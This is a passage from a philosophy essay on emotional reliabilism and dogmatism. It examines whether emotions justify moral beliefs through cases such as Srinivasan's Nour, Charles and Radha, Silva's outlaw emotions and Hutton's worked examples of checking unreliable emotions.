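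Harrison is still right about integration itself, and this reply hardly relies on it. The reply excludes her two subjects by requiring that the reliability lie in a disposition of their own. Tim's case shows how much depends on that requirement. His emotions may be as well integrated as anyone's, since he feels them often, connects them with his other beliefs, and might well stop believing that a snake is dangerous when he learns that it is made of rubber. To exclude him, Greco must say that the reliable disposition belongs to the demon. That is plausible while the demon intervenes from outside, but less so if an implant does the same job for thirty years and Tim's whole way of thinking develops around it. Integration was supposed to be the test of which processes are a person's own, and by that test the implant seems to have become part of Tim.

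Virtue reliabilists, who trace justification to the person's own reliable abilities, could add that an ability must be a skill. Sankey's *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* compares Truetemp with an archer, who becomes skilled by practising and following a teacher's instructions. Truetemp has never practised detecting the temperature, so on this view his reliable process is not a virtue. But requiring practice for every ability seems too strong. The same paper counts perception and memory among the natural capacities that virtue reliabilists recognise, and people don't learn to see by taking lessons. Carter also concludes that Tim lacks a skill, but his account of emotional skill concerns the person's dispositions and does not require lessons.

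### Which process to score

All these verdicts depend on which type of process we take to have produced the belief. As Anna's guilt showed, one belief can fall under broader and narrower types that differ in reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used it to argue that reliabilism is "radically incomplete" without a rule for choosing the type.

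The interviewer's suspicion shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose he has felt suspicious of a hundred candidates. In forty cases he was responding to evasive answers and similar signs, and he was right about thirty-six of those candidates. In the other sixty he was responding to the fact that the candidate was a woman, and he was right about fifteen.

| Type of process | Correct | Reliability |
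|---|---|---|
| Trusting suspicion of candidates | 51 of 100 | 0.51 |
| Trusting suspicion prompted by signs of dishonesty | 36 of 40 | 0.90 |
| Trusting suspicion prompted by bias | 15 of 60 | 0.25 |

If we score his suspicion as a whole, it is hardly more accurate than a coin toss, and even his well-founded suspicions don't justify his beliefs. If we score the causes separately, his suspicions justify his beliefs when they come from real signs but not when they come from bias. Harrison says an advantage of emotional reliabilism is that it can distinguish the observant interviewer from the biased one. But she formulates the theory in terms of whether basing beliefs about value on emotional experience is reliable, and that type is broader than any in the table. Taken literally, her formulation implies the same verdict for both interviewers, so the theory has this advantage only if it uses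 much narrower types.

One proposal is to use the types that ordinary people use. Beddor describes experiments in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For twelve of the sixteen clips, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a further experiment, participants' ratings of the reliability of the characters' methods correlated strongly with other participants' ratings of how justified the characters' beliefs were. These results are encouraging for reliabilism in general, but they may not help with the interviewers. Most people would probably say that both interviewers reached their conclusions by gut feeling, so the two would again receive the same score.

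Comesaña would identify the type of process by the evidence on which the person bases the belief. He argues that reliabilists are no worse off here than their rivals, who also need an account of what it is to base a belief on evidence, because any such account faces a similar problem. But if each interviewer's only evidence is that the candidate seems dishonest, they have the same evidence and so use the same type of process. To distinguish their processes, Comesaña would have to count the smirk and the evasive answers as part of the observant interviewer's evidence, even though she cannot say that she noticed them.

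Lyons's proposal does better. He identifies the type with the information-processing procedure that produced the belief, together with any psychological variables that regularly affect that procedure, such as how the person distributes her attention. If reading signs of dishonesty and reacting to a candidate's sex are different procedures, the interviewers receive different scores, even if neither they nor their colleagues can tell which procedure each interviewer used.

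In the caffeine case, the process type to evaluate under this proposal would be assessing one's day while full of caffeine, since a large dose plausibly affects how people assess the day ahead. That process would often produce needless worry on quiet days, so a reliabilist who counts those days can deny that it justifies the coffee drinker's beliefs. The proposal doesn't settle Tim's case, because the demon is not part of his psychology. His inner process may be the same whether or not the demon is there to help, so a reliabilist still has to decide which of those situations counts.

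Harrison says that reliabilists about emotion are no worse off with this problem than other reliabilists, since they can borrow whichever solution works best. In practice they may be somewhat worse off, because psychologists can say much more about the procedures behind recognising a face than about those behind guilt or indignation. Still, narrow types give sensible results in many ordinary cases. Ben's guilt is usually wrong because he often feels it about harmless pleasures. But if his guilt about broken promises comes from a different procedure and is usually right, a reliabilist can say that when he breaks a promise, his guilt justifies his belief that he did wrong.

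## A guest who senses racism she cannot point to: cases that favour externalism

Many people conclude from the case of Norman the clairvoyant that a belief can come from a reliable source and still be unjustified. Srinivasan describes three people whose beliefs she expects readers to judge as externalists do.

Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend from university. Her friend's father is polite, generous with the wine and curious about her, yet Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She can't recall anything he did that would show it, and if pressed, she would say that she "just knows". He does think of Arabs as fanatical and backward, and she subconsciously registered slight cues he gave off. Srinivasan judges that Nour's belief is justified, because it comes from a dependable sensitivity to racism and isn't true by luck, and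 Nour would lose knowledge if she talked herself out of it.

Charles, who comes from a working-class family, becomes a fellow of an Oxford college. The Master, who has the same background, assures him that he will be welcome, and Charles thinks him an excellent judge of this. Then a colleague who hears that Charles went to a state school remarks that he is "so well-spoken". Some fellows sing the Eton boating song around him in a pub, and he learns that they call him "Chavvy Charles", a sneer at his class. The Master tells him that the college is only being playful and that his background has made him oversensitive. In fact the Master has absorbed the outlook of the class he joined. Charles has never heard of this phenomenon, called false consciousness, but he goes on believing that the college is classist. Srinivasan grants that he may be a little dogmatic, perhaps even blameworthy, but holds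 that his belief remains justified.

Radha lives in rural India. Her husband, Krishnan, regularly beats her and tells her that she brought it on herself by being disobedient. Her parents, elders and friends agree with him, and she has never heard anyone say otherwise. She feels humiliated and guilty, and after long reflection on the roles of men and women she concludes that she deserves the beatings. Srinivasan judges that this belief is not justified. Radha has done as well as anyone could in her place, but a patriarchal ideology has distorted what people tell her, how she reflects, and her shame and remorse, so she has no reliable access to the moral facts.

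### Three older cases with the opposite verdicts

Srinivasan matches each of the three with a case that philosophers usually cite in favour of internalism. Nour resembles Norman, since each has an accurate power without knowing it. Charles resembles Mary, who sees a red sculpture in a gallery. An assistant then tells her that a hidden red light would make anything there look red. The assistant is lying, but Mary has no way of knowing this. She ignores the warning, and most philosophers say that she loses her justification by doing so. Radha resembles the brain in a vat, since both reason conscientiously from thoroughly misleading appearances.

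If the members of each pair are alike, nobody can consistently credit Nour but not Norman. An internalist must either find a relevant difference or explain why the new intuitions are untrustworthy. Externalists must explain away the old intuitions, and Srinivasan offers a way to do so. Nour, Charles and Radha live under what she calls bad ideology, in which widespread false beliefs sustain oppression. She suggests that when people think about such societies, they care less about whether a believer has been conscientious than about whether her society has distorted her access to the truth. She admits that this psychological explanation doesn't show which intuitions are correct. But if she had to discard some, she would choose those about clairvoyants and vats, because racism and sexism are common, unlike clairvoyance.

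Schwarz, in *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, shares her intuitions about all three people but doubts that these intuitions help externalism much. Nobody thought that externalist theories fail in every case, and one clear counterexample can refute an analysis. Three successes therefore don't make up for the failure in Norman's case unless the pairs match closely, and he thinks none of them do.

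### Giving Nour a feeling

As published, Nour's case is hardly about emotion. In an earlier draft, Srinivasan wrote that Nour could not shake "the feeling" that her host was racist. The published version has "the conviction" instead, and in both versions Nour has no distinctive experience of him as racist. In the published case she doesn't even consciously notice the inflections and glances that reveal his racism. The case is a problem for the view that every justified belief needs a conscious ground, but it doesn't refute emotional dogmatism, which is only the view that a suitable feeling is sufficient for justification.

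Suppose instead that Nour feels uneasy. Her stomach tightens whenever the father turns to her, and he strikes her as contemptuous despite his good manners. A dogmatist can now agree with Srinivasan that Nour has justification, though for a more modest belief. Unease might present the man as hostile or contemptuous, but it hardly presents him as prejudiced against Arabs. To conclude that, Nour would need a further premise, such as that he seemed at ease with everyone else.

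This agreement commits the dogmatist to saying that mistaken unease justifies beliefs too. Srinivasan imagines a duplicate of Nour whose host is merely awkward, and judges that this woman's belief is unjustified. If both women feel the same unease, a dogmatist has to treat them alike. In her earlier draft, Srinivasan also mentions a white person, used to privilege, who is suddenly treated as a racial equal and has a hunch that she is the victim of discrimination. If this woman feels vivid resentment, the dogmatist must say that it justifies her belief as long as she has no defeater.

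The awkward host is the smaller problem for dogmatists, because process reliabilism also implies that the duplicate's false belief is justified if her unease is usually right. Srinivasan can deny that it is justified because she thinks that only true beliefs are, but most reliabilists reject that view. Dogmatists and reliabilists do disagree about the resentful woman. Resentment at losing a privilege is a poor guide to discrimination, so reliabilists deny that her belief is justified, while dogmatists have to accept that it is.

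Reliabilism has its own awkward consequence, which is that Nour's justification depends on how common racism is around her. Suppose she feels uneasy with nine in ten racist hosts and with one in ten of the others. If 20 of every 100 hosts are racist, she will feel uneasy with 18 of those and with 8 of the other 80, so her unease will be right 18 times out of 26, or about 69 per cent of the time. If she moves somewhere more tolerant, where only 20 hosts in 1,000 are racist, it will be right 18 times out of 116, or about 16 per cent of the time. She is as good as before at telling racist hosts from others, but on the reliabilist account she has lost her justification by moving. A reliabilist can accept this, since the same feeling is worse evidence in the second place. An internalist will reply that Nour can't take account of a change she knows nothing about.

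#### What Nour knows about herself

Internalists can also question whether the original case is as clear as it looks. Johnson King (2020), in *Radical Internalism*, poses a dilemma about whether Nour has any grasp of her own reliability. If the thought that her host is racist just pops into her head, and she doesn't suspect that anyone could sense such things, it is hard to see why she believes it, and her belief no longer seems well justified. In a more natural version, Nour has met a lot of prejudice and has at least a dim idea that she notices it better than others do. Her belief then seems justified, but an internalist can explain why.

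This may well explain why readers are kinder to Nour than to Norman, since they probably imagine the more natural version. But it doesn't help an internalist who wants Nour's unease to justify her belief immediately. If Nour needs a justified view of her own reliability, her justification is no more immediate than it would be on Kriegel's account.

Schwarz instead imagines a host who isn't racist but has Asperger's syndrome, which shows only in subtle cues. Nour has learned to respond to these cues because her brother has it too. She comes to believe, correctly, that her host has it, but she can't say why. Schwarz finds this belief just as justified as the original one, though no ideology is involved. His own explanation is that people often pick up cues they can't name, so Nour has no strong reason to distrust her hunch, whereas Norman has a defeater, as Goldman also argued.

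The variant counts against Srinivasan's explanation of the intuitions but not against the verdict on Nour, and Srinivasan says that her challenge doesn't depend on the explanation. Schwarz's alternative is also incomplete, because it explains only why Norman's belief is defeated. The absence of a reason for distrust isn't itself a ground for belief, so an access internalist still has to say what Nour's ground is. Her unease could be that ground, but this answer has the drawback already described.

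### Charles and the evidence against him

Unlike Nour, Charles can describe exactly what happened. He sits "uncomfortably silent" during the boating song, but his belief rests on the incidents as much as on any discomfort. The issue is whether he may keep that belief after hearing from the Master.

Schwarz argues that Charles has less reason to change his mind than Mary has. He supposes that one in a thousand things that look red is really white under red light, so that Mary starts out 99.9 per cent sure. To see the effect of the assistant's announcement, suppose that assistants say such things about half of the sculptures lit in that way and about one in ten thousand that are really red. By Bayes' theorem, Mary's confidence should then be

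(0.999 × 0.0001) / (0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

Charles is also 99.9 per cent sure when he goes to the Master, but he has already concluded that the Master's first assurance was wrong, so he would expect a second one whether or not the college is classist. If he puts the chance of hearing it at 80 per cent in a classist college and 100 per cent in any other, his confidence hardly falls.

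This difference between the two cases lets an internalist accept Srinivasan's verdict on Charles. But the calculation assumes that the incidents made Charles almost certain, and the Master disputes that. He denies that there is classism in the college, and he also offers Charles a reason to think that he reads insults into harmless remarks. If Charles took this seriously, he would have to lower his starting figure too.

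Johnson King thinks that Charles would be wrong to dismiss such a warning, and she argues for this with a case that divides our sympathies. Alice, who is white, senses that her colleague Liam, who is black, speaks to her more dismissively than he does to men. When she confronts him, he replies that people constantly accuse him of aggression because of a stereotype about black men, and he reminds her of times when he was especially gracious. Alice refuses to consider this. Johnson King stipulates that Alice has reliably detected Liam's sexism, but still finds her belief poorly justified.

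The case is persuasive, and it suggests that Charles appeals partly because the reader knows whose side to take. It counts only against what Srinivasan calls pure externalism, on which a reliably formed belief is justified whatever evidence the person has against it. As Johnson King herself points out, most externalists already require a justified believer to have no strong evidence against her belief.

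Emotional reliabilists and dogmatists both need to know how much such evidence weakens the justification an emotion provides. Magalotti (2024), in *Emotional unreliability and epistemic defeat*, argues that it sometimes does so less than philosophers assume. Her character Helena knows that she is a hothead, who gets angry with a bus driver for arriving two minutes late in a snowstorm. Over the years she has also often noticed her department treating women worse than men. When it promotes Felix over Joan, who is the better philosopher, Helena is furious. Magalotti thinks that Helena may treat this anger as a reason to believe the decision was unfair, even though she knows her anger is unreliable, because what she has noticed supports the anger. The same could be true of Charles if the boating song and the nickname made him angry. But his anger would then give him a reason only because of his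 other evidence, and Magalotti concludes that emotions give reasons for belief only when they rest on further reasons.

### Radha's remorse as a test of emotional dogmatism

Radha's case bears most directly on the emotions of the three. She can find her shame and remorse by introspection, but what they present to her is false. Nobody has ever given her a reason to doubt them, so emotional dogmatism implies that they justify her belief. If Srinivasan is right that her belief is unjustified, emotional dogmatism is wrong.

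Radha's remorse is a problem for the dogmatist even if it doesn't directly support her belief that she deserves the beatings. It directly supports her belief that she did wrong by disobeying, which is also false. The further step to believing that she deserves the beatings may come from her elders. By an internalist's standards, she has a good deal of justification even if an emotion alone provides only some, because her elders and her own reflection also support what she believes.

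Internalists outside the dispute about emotion have more ways to respond. Schwarz notes that the brain in a vat has a perceptual appearance of hands, which is evidence that it has them. Radha has no perceptual appearance that she deserves the beatings. She has only heard people defend that view, and Schwarz denies that this is evidence in itself. But he leaves out her remorse, which dogmatists about emotion must count as an appearance of the relevant kind.

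Johnson King finds another difference between Radha and the brain in a vat. The brain has a counterpart with the same experiences who really does have hands, which is why it seems unfair to deny the brain justification. Radha has no such counterpart, because nobody in circumstances just like hers could deserve the beatings. Srinivasan replies with the example of a scientist who tests a contaminated water sample before anyone knows what water is made of. The scientist gets misleading evidence that water is not H₂O, though water could not have been anything else. Evidence can therefore support an impossible claim, and Radha's remorse may likewise support the claim that she deserves the beatings.

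Some moral rationalists would say that any competent adult can discover by reflection that a husband may not beat his wife, so Radha can't have reflected properly. Srinivasan finds this implausible, and it wouldn't help the dogmatist even if it were true. If Radha could discover a defeater but hasn't, she doesn't possess that information, and her remorse feels the same in the meantime.

The remaining option is to accept that Radha is justified. Johnson King does so for a version of the case in which Radha keeps examining her beliefs and always returns to the same conclusion. She argues that people earn justification by working to find the gaps and distortions in their evidence, which makes Radha's belief "fairly well-justified". Denying this would treat Radha as a helpless dupe. Johnson King admits the uncomfortable result that Radha has less justification if oppression has left her with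 too little confidence to inquire at all. The view also does not support dogmatism, since Radha earns her justification by reflecting, and a woman who simply took her remorse at face value would have very little.

Dogmatists who accept that Radha is justified must also consider her husband, Krishnan. He presumably feels indignant when Radha disobeys him, and his indignation makes it seem to him that she deserves a beating. If he has never met anyone who disagrees, dogmatism implies that he is justified in believing it. Readers who want to give Radha credit for doing her best will be much less willing to call Krishnan justified.

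#### Whether politics explains the verdict

People may refuse to call Radha's belief justified because doing so sounds like approving of it. Srinivasan tests this suspicion with the case of Thomas, who grows up among people convinced by a bad left-wing ideology that abortion is permissible. She asks readers to suppose that abortion really is wrong and that Thomas senses this. Srinivasan thinks abortion is permissible, but she still has the intuition that Thomas would be justified in believing it wrong.

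Thomas holds a true belief against the pressure of those around him, so he is a counterpart of Charles rather than Radha. A better test is the woman in one of Srinivasan's footnotes who falsely believes that she deserves the last slice of cake. Her friends, family, gut instincts and careful deliberation all support the belief. Srinivasan suspects that internalists will be much readier to call this belief justified than Radha's, and she takes the contrast as a sign that bad ideology matters to the intuition. But the two women have the same kinds of support for their beliefs, and the most obvious difference is that Radha's belief is vile while the other is harmless. So the contrast also fits the suspicion that moral disapproval has affected the verdict on Radha.

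### Justification and excuse

Srinivasan can deny that Radha is justified without blaming her, because an excuse is different from a justification. In Srinivasan's example, a driver who backs out carefully and runs over your dog is excused for killing it, but not justified. Radha likewise has an excuse for her false belief. An externalist can say the same of the brain in a vat, whose beliefs Goldman would call weakly justified.

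Excuses come in degrees. Srinivasan suggests that an unemployed coal miner who wrongly blames immigrants for his situation has a better excuse than a Wall Street trader who thinks he deserves his wealth because he works hard. But a blameless belief can be excused, or weakly justified, whether or not it has support. In *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry* (2021), Pettigrew gives the example of a belief secretly implanted in someone's brain, which most internalists would excuse but not call justified. Radha's belief, by contrast, has support from her emotions, her elders and her own reasoning.

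Pettigrew would keep both notions, because he thinks the word "justification" covers several concepts that suit different purposes, and that the internalist one has political uses. Nour and Charles are both vulnerable to gaslighting, in which someone leads a person to distrust her own sound judgment. Gaslighting works on people who reason well by internalist standards, because they give up beliefs they can no longer defend. Other forms of manipulation depend on bad reasoning. Suppose police test all 100,000 residents of a town for a match with DNA from a murder, using a test that gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. About 1,000 innocent people will match, so a match alone leaves roughly one chance in a thousand that the person is guilty. A prosecutor who mentions only the 1 per cent can count on jurors to infer that the defendant is almost certainly guilty. The jurors need training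 in probability, but someone being gaslit needs better information, and Pettigrew thinks we need the internalist concept to distinguish the two cases.

On this proposal, Radha's remorse gives her one kind of justification but not another, so reliabilists and dogmatists about emotion could both be right. They would still disagree about which kind knowledge requires. Radha doesn't know that she deserves the beatings, because she doesn't deserve them, but Nour may well know that her host is racist. Srinivasan thinks only an externalist can explain why Nour knows this.

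### Anger that conflicts with what one believes

Radha's remorse agrees with everything she has learned, but other people in oppressive societies have feelings that contradict their upbringing. The philosopher Alison Jaggar named these outlaw emotions. *The Epistemic Role of Outlaw Emotions* (Silva 2021) defines them as emotions in tension with a large set of the person's beliefs, unlike fear of a dog that one believes to be harmless, which may conflict with only that belief.

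Silva's main example is Raquel, whose society has no concept of sexual harassment. While she is out with friends one night, a man she has never met squeezes part of her body, smiles and walks away. Some of her friends are excited for her and others are jealous. Raquel believes she should be flattered, and partly is, but she also feels uneasy and angry. On the basis of these feelings, she comes to believe that what he did was not okay. Her belief seems justified, and her anger seems to be what justifies it. Her case is similar to Nour's, but with emotion as the basis for the belief.

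The justificatory thesis looks well suited to Raquel, since it doesn't require her to know why she is angry. Silva argues that it fails her all the same:

1. On the justificatory thesis, an emotion justifies a belief about value only if nothing defeats the justification.
2. Someone with an outlaw emotion already believes things that contradict what the emotion presents, and these beliefs are defeaters.
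3. So the justification that an outlaw emotion provides is always defeated.

Brady's rival view, that emotions only prompt people to look for reasons, does no better. Raquel would have to look for reasons using the same beliefs that make her anger puzzling. Women in her position have often needed years of talking to one another before they could say what was wrong, and on Brady's view her belief would be unjustified until then.

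The word "always" in the conclusion seems too strong. If Raquel's anger is evidence that the man wronged her, it is also evidence against her belief that he paid her a compliment, and she should believe whatever the stronger evidence supports. But her upbringing has given her a great many beliefs that count against the view that he wronged her, so Silva is probably right about most cases.

The natural reply is that only justified beliefs can be defeaters, and Raquel's belief about the compliment isn't justified. Internalists have trouble saying this. They might count a belief as justified only if it would survive reflection, but Raquel's probably would, because she would reflect with the rest of her outlook intact. If they require reflection by someone enlightened by years of feminist discussion, they seem to have chosen the requirement for its result. They might instead credit Raquel with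 hidden reasons that outweigh her oppressive beliefs, but Silva argues that in such cases most of what is in the person's mind supports the oppressive beliefs.

An externalist can say that oppression makes people unreliable about matters such as relations between men and women. Silva doubts this too, because oppressive beliefs are often self-fulfilling. In a society that punishes women for assertiveness, the belief that women are submissive may be accurate. If the same process also leads people to believe that women should be submissive, then that false belief comes from a mostly reliable process and is justified. This objection depends on treating the two beliefs as products of one process. A reliabilist can separate observing how women behave from inferring how they ought to behave, and the inference is very unreliable. So the externalist reply is better than Silva allows, though it requires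 reliabilists to give up the common view that even an unjustified belief can be a defeater.

Silva's own proposal combines reliabilism with standpoint epistemology, which holds that oppressed people are better placed than others to understand their oppression. She suggests that a belief can defeat an outlaw emotion's justification only if the belief is justified and is disproportionately common among these better-placed people. Men are more likely than women to think Raquel should be flattered, so that belief can't defeat her anger's justification. The proposal gives the right result for Raquel, but it makes her justification depend on who else believes she should be flattered. If the women in Radha's village had the task of teaching girls to obey, they might accept the duty of obedience more widely than the men. Radha's flash of anger at Krishnan could then fail to justify her belief that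 he had wronged her.

Harrison's *Emotion, Epistemic Justification, and Oppressive Structures* (2020) illustrates this problem for dogmatism with two women who are sexually harassed by male colleagues. One is angry but can't say why, since she believes that remarks like theirs are harmless. The other has learned to blame women for harassment and feels ashamed of her own behaviour. The first woman's belief defeats the justification her anger would have given her, but nothing defeats the justification from the second woman's shame, which fits her other beliefs. Dogmatism therefore implies that the misplaced shame justifies a belief and the accurate anger does not. A reliabilist can reverse these verdicts if she assesses the reliability of anger and shame separately and denies that the first woman's belief is a defeater.

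## A person who checks her unreliable emotions: accounts based on skill

A reliabilist can side with the angry woman against the ashamed one only if anger like hers is in fact reliable. Critics doubt that moral emotions are reliable enough to justify anything. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, calls this the unreliability problem. He states it for knowledge, but on a reliabilist view it applies to justification too:

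1. Emotions can justify moral beliefs only if forming moral beliefs from emotions is a reliable process.
2. People's moral emotions often fail to fit.
3. So anyone who believes whatever her emotions present will form many false beliefs, and her emotions will not justify even the true ones.

Hutton accepts the second step for two reasons. First, people learn their emotional responses in flawed societies, so someone who grew up among homophobes may feel indignant when two men kiss in public. Second, emotions vary with things that have no bearing on right and wrong. Someone having a bad day may take offence at an innocent remark, and experiments suggest that hangovers, irritating noises and foul smells have similar effects. Hutton treats this experimental evidence as provisional because results in social psychology have been hard to replicate.

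Harrison points out that the critics must show that emotions are generally unreliable, not just that they occasionally misfire, since everyone agrees that the justification is defeasible. She thinks they have not shown this. One argument is that values are obscure, because people disagree about whether a joke is offensive far more than about whether a door is red. She replies that if values were that obscure, reasoning about them would be no more reliable than feeling, and we would have no moral knowledge at all. Another is that people's beliefs and desires distort their emotions, as when a man hurrying home for the last episode of a series gets angry with slow pedestrians. But background beliefs can also improve emotions. Someone who knows how hard a piece of music is to play will admire the right performances.

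These replies put the burden of proof on the critics, which is enough for a stalemate. But a reliabilist who claims that Anna's guilt justifies her belief needs positive reasons to think her guilt is reliable.

### Virtuous people and everyone else

Pelser answers that some people's emotions are reliable. Virtues are partly dispositions to feel the right emotion towards the right object, at the right time and to the right degree. A just person gets angry at injustice and stays calm when a decision merely disappoints her. So if some people have virtues, their emotions can justify beliefs.

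Carter accepts this but thinks it credits too few people with justified moral beliefs. Sight justifies the beliefs of the unvirtuous as well as the virtuous, and defenders of the justificatory thesis wanted emotions to work the same way. They also wanted emotions to end the regress of moral reasons for people in general. If only a virtuous minority have emotions that can do this, most of what ordinary people seem to know about right and wrong has no foundation. Ernest Sosa had similarly complained that Descartes's demand for certainty left too small a foundation for knowledge.

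The minority may be very small. Harrison discusses a 1972 experiment in which people who had just found a dime in a payphone were much more likely than others to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. Some philosophers infer from such results that stable virtues hardly exist. Others reply that picking up papers is too trivial to reveal anyone's character.

Carter's objection is less damaging if a person can have one virtue without the others, as Harrison notes most virtue ethicists allow. A vain and cowardly man might have an excellent sense of when someone is being cruel to a child, and his indignation at such cruelty could then be reliable. People with some reliable emotions would therefore far outnumber virtuous people. This doesn't show how many such people there are, and it doesn't help someone whose emotions about a subject are often right but not often enough to be reliable.

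### Withholding belief when something seems off

Hutton's solution is meant for people of that kind. He argues that a person can form reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions if she knows when not to believe them, and he introduces the idea with an example about eyesight. Saira sees well by day and badly at night. Of 1,000 visual experiences, she has 500 in daylight, of which 495 are accurate, and 500 in the dark, of which 250 are. If she believed everything she saw, 74.5 per cent of her beliefs would be true. But she withholds judgement in the dark and forms only the 500 daylight beliefs, so 99 per cent of her beliefs are true even though her eyesight is no better.

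Amina does something similar with her moral emotions. Of every 1,000 she has, 800 are fitting and 200 are not. Sometimes she also has a negative feeling about the emotion itself, such as embarrassment at being indignant. Hutton calls this a negative metaemotion. It accompanies 160 of her unfitting emotions and 40 of her fitting ones, and she withholds belief whenever she has it. She therefore forms 800 beliefs, of which 760 (95 per cent) are true.

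Hutton remarks that Amina's metaemotions are no more reliable than her other emotions, since each kind goes wrong one time in five. This comparison understates how well she can tell fitting emotions from unfitting ones. Her warnings accompany 80 per cent of her unfitting emotions but only 5 per cent of her fitting ones. If we count the absence of a warning as a judgement that the emotion is fitting, she sorts 920 of her 1,000 emotions correctly, although only 800 of them are fitting.

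A general formula shows which features of the example matter. Let *p* be the share of a person's emotions that fit, *h* the share of her unfitting emotions that come with a warning, and *f* the share of her fitting emotions that do. If she withholds belief at every warning, the ratio of true to false beliefs is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*).

Checking improves a person's reliability exactly when *h* is greater than *f*. Amina starts with four fitting emotions for each unfitting one. Her warnings multiply this ratio by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, so she ends with 19 true beliefs for each false one. The table gives the results for other kinds of warning.

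| Warnings accompany | True beliefs | False beliefs | Share true | True beliefs forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotions | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0 |
| 80% of unfitting and 5% of fitting emotions (Hutton's example) | 760 | 40 | 95% | 40 |
| 20% of both, at random | 640 | 160 | 80% | 160 |
| 80% of unfitting and 20% of fitting emotions | 640 | 40 | 94.1% | 160 |

If the warnings come at random, Amina gives up 160 true beliefs and is no more reliable than if she had never checked. If they flag most unfitting emotions but also a fifth of the fitting ones, her reliability is hardly lower than in Hutton's example, but she gives up four times as many true beliefs. The reliabilist's fraction does not count the true beliefs she gives up, just as it does not count the wrongs Anna commits without feeling guilty.

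The result also depends on how often a person's emotions fit before she checks them. With Hutton's warnings, someone whose emotions fit only half the time would reach about 83 per cent reliability. If only a fifth of Ben's guilt fits, he would reach about 54 per cent, even with warnings as good as Amina's. Hutton concedes that people whose emotions are badly out of line with the moral facts cannot gain moral knowledge from them.

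#### Adding a second warning

Amina can do better by also heeding feelings of uncertainty. In Hutton's extended example, these accompany 160 unfitting and 40 fitting emotions, just as her metaemotions do. At least one of the two warnings accompanies 192 of her 200 unfitting emotions but only 48 of her 800 fitting ones. She forms beliefs from the other 760 emotions, and 752 of those beliefs (98.9 per cent) are true. Hutton compares her with a gardener who misidentifies one or two flowers in a hundred. We would normally say that this gardener knows a fuchsia when she sees one.

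The improvement depends on an assumption about how the warnings overlap. Metaemotions miss 40 of the unfitting emotions, and uncertainty catches 32 of those. That is 80 per cent, the same as its success rate for unfitting emotions in general, so Hutton is treating the two warnings as statistically independent for unfitting emotions, which is where Amina most needs independence. But the false alarms mostly coincide, which limits how many true beliefs she gives up. If both warnings missed the same 40 unfitting emotions, she would have 752 true beliefs and 40 false ones. Her reliability would be about 95 per cent, no better than with metaemotions alone.

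Hutton chose all these figures for illustration and did not measure anyone's emotions. The figures show that unreliable emotions can lead to reliable beliefs. Whether this happens in ordinary people depends on what warnings they have, which Hutton acknowledges is an empirical matter.

### Which warnings people have

Hutton proposes five kinds of warning:

- **Negative feelings about the emotion**, such as embarrassment at one's own anger.
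- **Feelings of uncertainty**, as when someone is indignant at a remark but unsure that it was really wrong.
- **Moods that make no sense to the person.** A traveller whom strangers have robbed and cheated has reason to feel on edge, and his unease may make him suspicious at the right moments. Someone whose neighbour's lawnmower has made her irritable has no such reason, so she should be slower to trust her indignation.
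- **Conflicts with beliefs.** She may be indignant at one act while seeing no relevant difference between it and another that she considers innocent, or she may suspect that she is biased against the person she is angry with.
- **Other people's reactions**, including their emotions, their doubts and what they make of her mood.

Another person can help you check your emotions even if she is no better at judging them than you are. Suppose each of you has a 95 per cent chance of noticing something wrong with any unfitting emotion of yours. If the two chances are independent, at least one of you will notice 99.75 per cent of the time.

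The fourth kind of warning requires moral beliefs that are already fairly accurate, and a philosopher who traces all moral knowledge to emotion has to explain where those beliefs come from. Hutton suggests that they could come from earlier emotions. If a person's first beliefs are moderately accurate, she can use them to discard some unfitting emotions. Her next beliefs are then more accurate, and she can use those to check later emotions. This would let people improve without any independent access to moral truth. But the same process can also reinforce mistaken beliefs. Ben's early guilt gave him the belief that pleasure is sinful, so when he checks his later guilt against that belief, the guilt seems fitting.

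#### A bias that sets off no warning

The interviewer who distrusts women may have none of the five. His suspicion feels warranted, he is in his usual mood, he has never doubted his fairness, and the rest of the panel share his prejudice. Suppose half of Amina's 200 unfitting emotions come from a prejudice of this kind, and her two warnings catch none of these but work as well as before on the other half, missing only 4. She then forms 104 false beliefs alongside her 752 true ones, so her reliability is 87.9 per cent. Even if she caught every other unfitting emotion, it would be only slightly above 88 per cent. Every belief she bases on an emotion caused by her prejudice is false, which the overall figure does not show.

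Independence is also hardest to achieve here. An upbringing that makes a person indignant at gay couples will probably also stop her feeling embarrassed about her indignation, and her beliefs and friends will have come from the same upbringing. The five warnings then all fail together. Hutton accepts that a bad moral ideology can prevent people from gaining knowledge in this way.

In a bad society, warnings may even accompany fitting emotions more often than unfitting ones. Raquel's anger at the man who groped her conflicted with her beliefs and puzzled her friends, while a woman who felt flattered would have had no warning. If warnings accompanied 20 per cent of a person's fitting emotions and only 5 per cent of her unfitting ones, checking would lower her reliability from 80 to about 77 per cent. Charles, too, would have to treat the Master's reassurance as a reason to stop believing that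 his college is classist. Hutton's best answer is his remark that feminist groups in the 1960s deliberately pooled their feelings to learn from them. Raquel would have better warnings in such a group than among her friends, but she may have to trust her anger before she has any reason to look for such a group.

Warnings can also be too broad. Hutton counts believing that one's emotions are unreliable in a given context as a reason to withhold judgment. Helena the hothead believes this about her anger, so she would have to ignore even her anger at Felix's promotion, which Magalotti thinks she may trust. She would do better to distrust her anger at bus drivers but keep an open mind about her anger at promotions. This takes a finer skill than withholding judgment whenever she is angry.

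### Producing the right emotion and believing it

Hutton's account improves the step from emotion to belief but leaves the emotions as they are. Carter thinks justification requires skill both in having emotions and in forming beliefs from them. He argues for this with two characters. The first is Tim, who takes his emotions at face value, and they are fitting only because a demon gives him fitting ones.

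The second, Tim\*, has fitting emotions without any help. He fears what is fearsome and admires people who are admirable. But left to himself, he would draw the wrong conclusions from these emotions. If he felt afraid of a dog, for example, he would conclude that it was funny or disgusting. A benevolent demon prevents this by making him take his emotions at face value. His beliefs about value are therefore as accurate as Tim's, and Carter thinks they are no better justified.

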